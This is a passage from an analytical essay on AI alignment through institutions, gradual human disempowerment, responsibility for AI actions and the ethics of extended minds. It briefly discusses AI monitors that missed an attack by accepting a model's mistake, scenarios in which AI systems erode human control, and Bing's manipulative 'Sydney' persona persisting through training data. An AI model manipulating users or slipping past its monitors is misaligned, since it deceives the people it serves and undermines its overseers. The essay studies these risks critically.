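They think even a single model can work like a group. In an earlier study, they found that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B write out something like a debate, in which different perspectives question and correct one another. Developers had not trained the models to do this. Strengthening the debate made the models more accurate, which suggests that the debate contributes to the result and isn't just a style of writing.

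Evans and colleagues compare training a model on people's ratings to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that this method can work for billions of agents. They instead propose "institutional alignment", which relies more on roles and rules than on each agent's character. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, an attorney and a jury are supposed to do, whoever they are. In the same way, a labour department's AI system could check a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's system could check a government department's risk assessments.

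Roles restrain people. A judge who dislikes the defendant still has to give reasons, and a higher court can overturn the ruling. But checking works best when the checkers make different mistakes. If one auditor misses a tenth of violations, two independent auditors will both miss only a hundredth, whereas two copies of the same model may both miss the full tenth. Anthropic's monitors would have missed the software-library attack because they accepted the model's mistake. Institutions made of AI systems would therefore need systems that really differ from one another, not just systems with different job titles.

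The proposal is also hard to reconcile with inseparability, although two of its three authors have argued that AI is continuous with human intelligence or culture. Evans and colleagues want governments to give their auditing systems distinct values, such as transparency and due process, so that these systems can oppose the ones companies use. An auditing system could not do this if its values were inseparable from the company's.

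The Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports a related talk that Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, gave in November 2025. Weyl thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as religions, states and other collectives that can do what no individual could. One of his examples is the Japanese *kaizen* system, in which factory workers learned enough about the whole production process to improve their own part of it. He warned that "when we separate digital systems from people, we make them dangerous", because the systems lose the feedback that keeps them stable.

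This is advice about how to build AI, and nobody would need it if AI goals could not separate from human values. Weyl's examples are also less reassuring than he suggests. Corporations consist of people and get constant feedback from customers, yet tobacco companies spent decades defending a product that killed many of those customers.

### Losing influence without an enemy

Institutions have had a strong reason to look after people because they could not run without them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could remove this reason. They use "alignment" to mean how far an institution gives people what they want. People maintain this alignment deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because firms, cultures and states depend on human work and thought. Kulveit's team thinks this second influence is easy to underrate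 because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

People could lose this influence even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and attributes it to many agents acting at once.

In the economy, the mechanism is competition. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour. People earn money by making things for one another, so it pays to make what people want. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut its rivals, who then have to do the same or close. As wages shrink, firms have less to gain from serving people who live on them.

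People might still be comfortable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they now spend 70 of every 100 units an economy produces. If the economy grows tenfold and their spending only doubles, they will spend 140 units out of 1,000. Their share will have fallen from 70 to 14 per cent, and most production will serve other ends. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their more extreme scenario, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until many can no longer afford necessities. People may get little warning from wages, because in their simplified model pay rises at first and collapses before automation is complete.

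Culture has had a different safeguard, which is that ideas need people to spread them. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, select and pass on most of what circulates, a harmful idea could outlast the people it harms. Kulveit's team gives a small early example in Sydney, a moody, manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes produced in 2023. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and this material entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now make even another company's model take on the same character. This shows that a pattern can persist in models that nobody designed to have it, although people did most of the spreading.

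States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state living on the profits of AI to a "rentier state", which lives largely on oil or similar revenue and has less need to listen to its population. Automated police would also never refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Norway is an exception to the comparison with oil, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army, while a fully automated state would not need its citizens for that work.

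### Whether people would stop it

Kulveit's team argues that using a healthy institution to correct an unhealthy one can move the problem from one to the other. If AI takes people's jobs, for example, the government could tax the companies and pay everyone an income. The payments would prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies that profit from automation could also use their money to influence the state.

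Pensioners are a counterexample to part of this reply. Many live on public money and pay little tax, but governments are afraid to offend them because they vote. So economic dependence need not mean political weakness as long as elections decide who governs. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that elections may survive while politicians rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing ones mean. Their argument is therefore strongest when automation reaches both the economy and the government.

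Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat technology as if it developed by itself and society merely gave way. He writes that every feedback loop in these accounts makes things worse, whereas real societies also push back. People act on what they expect. For example, customers who believe their bank will fail withdraw their savings and so make it fail. The expectation of advanced AI could likewise set off political conflict long before the technology arrives, a break that Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

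Jedlička is right that Kulveit's team says little about organised opposition, but they do explain why it might fail. Firms and countries that refuse to automate may lose to those that automate, and surveillance could stop a protest before it starts. The disagreement is partly about timing. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so resistance has the best chance early on, when people may still be getting richer and have the least reason to resist. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but he doesn't show that the conflict would end well for people.

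Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how likely their scenario is, and their case for it rests on incentives and historical comparisons. They do suggest measures to track, such as labour's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Their scenario also makes the idea that AI's goals all come from us much less reassuring, because the firms and governments that use AI could stop serving people even if that idea is true.

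### Who answers for the result

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List borrows the case from Pettit to illustrate a responsibility gap. He would hold the company itself responsible, as well as any individuals at fault.

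List thinks AI systems could create similar gaps, for example if a medical system harms a patient although its developer, owner and operator were all careful. Blaming the machine would help only if it were fit to bear responsibility. For that, an agent must be able to make moral judgements and act on them, have the relevant information and control its choices. Well-run companies can meet these conditions, but in 2021 List did not think any AI system did. He proposed that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes work only if the system, or a legal representative, can take responsibility for what it does. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that a requirement for "moral" AI is too onerous. It adds that an agreement to transfer liability needs some independent reason for holding the new party responsible.

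Those who regard AI as an extension of people disagree about responsibility. *Extended human agency* (Noller, 2024) describes AI as part of human action. Noller argues that AI always receives its purposes from people, so people remain ultimately responsible, and he rejects the view that they share responsibility with machines. This prevents companies from blaming their software. But "people" includes both the woman in Lisbon and the developer who earned the commission. *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction* (Noller, 2025) addresses this difficulty by discussing critics who warn that corporate interests can enter a person's extended mind and work against her.

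List's account is more useful here. He holds people responsible for an AI system's actions if they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it. The woman authorised her assistant to make bookings, while the developer designed it and knew about the commission. The developer therefore bears most of the responsibility for the extra €180, provided it arranged or tolerated the preference for expensive hotels. A court could reach this conclusion without deciding whether the assistant had a goal of its own.

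Pellegrino and Garasic (2020), in *Artificial intelligences as extended minds. Why not?*, start from the extended mind thesis, as Noller does, and arrive at responsible machines:

1. Having a mind is enough to make something a candidate for responsibility.
2. Human minds are systems that can include notebooks, computers and other non-living parts.
3. A system made entirely of non-living parts need not differ in any important way.
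4. So AI systems could have minds and be responsible for what they do.

Pellegrino and Garasic present this as a possibility that depends on the extended mind thesis. Step 1 is too broad as it stands, since a toddler has a mind and we don't hold her responsible for a broken vase. Step 3 is also doubtful. A concert hall contributes to the sound of an orchestra but makes no music when empty, and Otto's notebook may likewise do no thinking without Otto. Pellegrino and Garasic can point out that AI systems now process language and recognise faces, which people once thought only brains could do. That is a better argument, but it rests on what the machines can do and doesn't need the extended mind thesis.

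### Damage to a part of a person

Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings could be as serious as interfering with the person. Chalmers later said that stealing his smartphone would be closer to assault than to theft, as quoted in Autonomy's *The ethics of extension*. Carter and Palermos developed this idea in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition* (2016), where they define personal assault as intentional harm to a part of a person that is responsible for her mental or other faculties. If some devices are such parts, intentionally damaging them is assault.

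Carter and Palermos's test for whether a device qualifies is stricter in one respect than constant use, because the person and the device must continuously affect each other. A list of phone numbers fails because information flows only one way when somebody looks up a number. Carter and Palermos imagine a hacker ruining two men's laptops. One laptop is new, but the other man has spent two years arranging his to suit the way he works. On their view, the hacker has damaged the first man's property but assaulted the second man. An AI assistant that learns from its user while she adapts to it could pass this test.

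Carter and Palermos also discuss the artist Neil Harbisson, who was born unable to see colours and wears a device, fixed to his skull, that turns them into sounds. In 2012 police officers tried to pull it off his head because they thought he was filming them. Carter and Palermos think that if the officers had damaged only the device, so that every colour sounded wrong, it would be prejudice in favour of flesh to call this mere property damage, and most people would probably agree.

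One objection is that a device, unlike a brain, can be replaced. Carter and Palermos answer that natural limbs will be replaceable too once bionic ones work as well, and that destroying someone's arm would still be an assault. They concede that a backup can make the loss of a laptop trivial, but attacking the backup would then be the serious harm. Their definition of assault requires intent to harm, so a developer that withdrew an AI model to save money would not be assaulting its users, however much they relied on it.

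The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2017), which examined the argument, predicts that more people will feel personally attacked as they come to depend on their devices. Such feelings are weak evidence about where a person ends, since people also feel violated when a burglar goes through their letters. Capriati (2026), reviewing Palermos's later book in *Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law*, worries that this approach may treat different things as too similar.

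In *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, Ruiz Rivera investigates whether the extended mind thesis matches our moral and legal judgements better than its rivals do, which would give the thesis some support. But the embedded view can explain many of the same judgements. Someone who injures a blind woman's guide dog does her a grave wrong because she depends on the dog to get around, and we can say so without deciding whether the dog is part of her. The law could punish damage to an essential AI assistant more severely for the same reason.

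The guide dog has also been wronged, since it feels pain. Even if the dog were part of its handler, it would still have its own interest in avoiding pain, just as the husband who remembers names for his wife still has his own wish to go home. If an AI system could be conscious, it might likewise be part of a person and have its own interests. List thinks a conscious AI system might deserve a stronger moral status, but he calls the prospect very hypothetical. He treats legal personhood as a separate question. Companies can own property and sign contracts because they could not do their work otherwise, and nobody has to believe that companies can suffer to give them these rights. A legislature could give AI systems similar rights for equally practical reasons.

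The woman may erase the travel assistant's memory whenever she likes if the assistant has no interests, because doing so can harm only her. If it can suffer, she has to consider how the erasure would affect it, even if that memory is also part of her own mind. A developer that deliberately corrupted the memory might then wrong them both.
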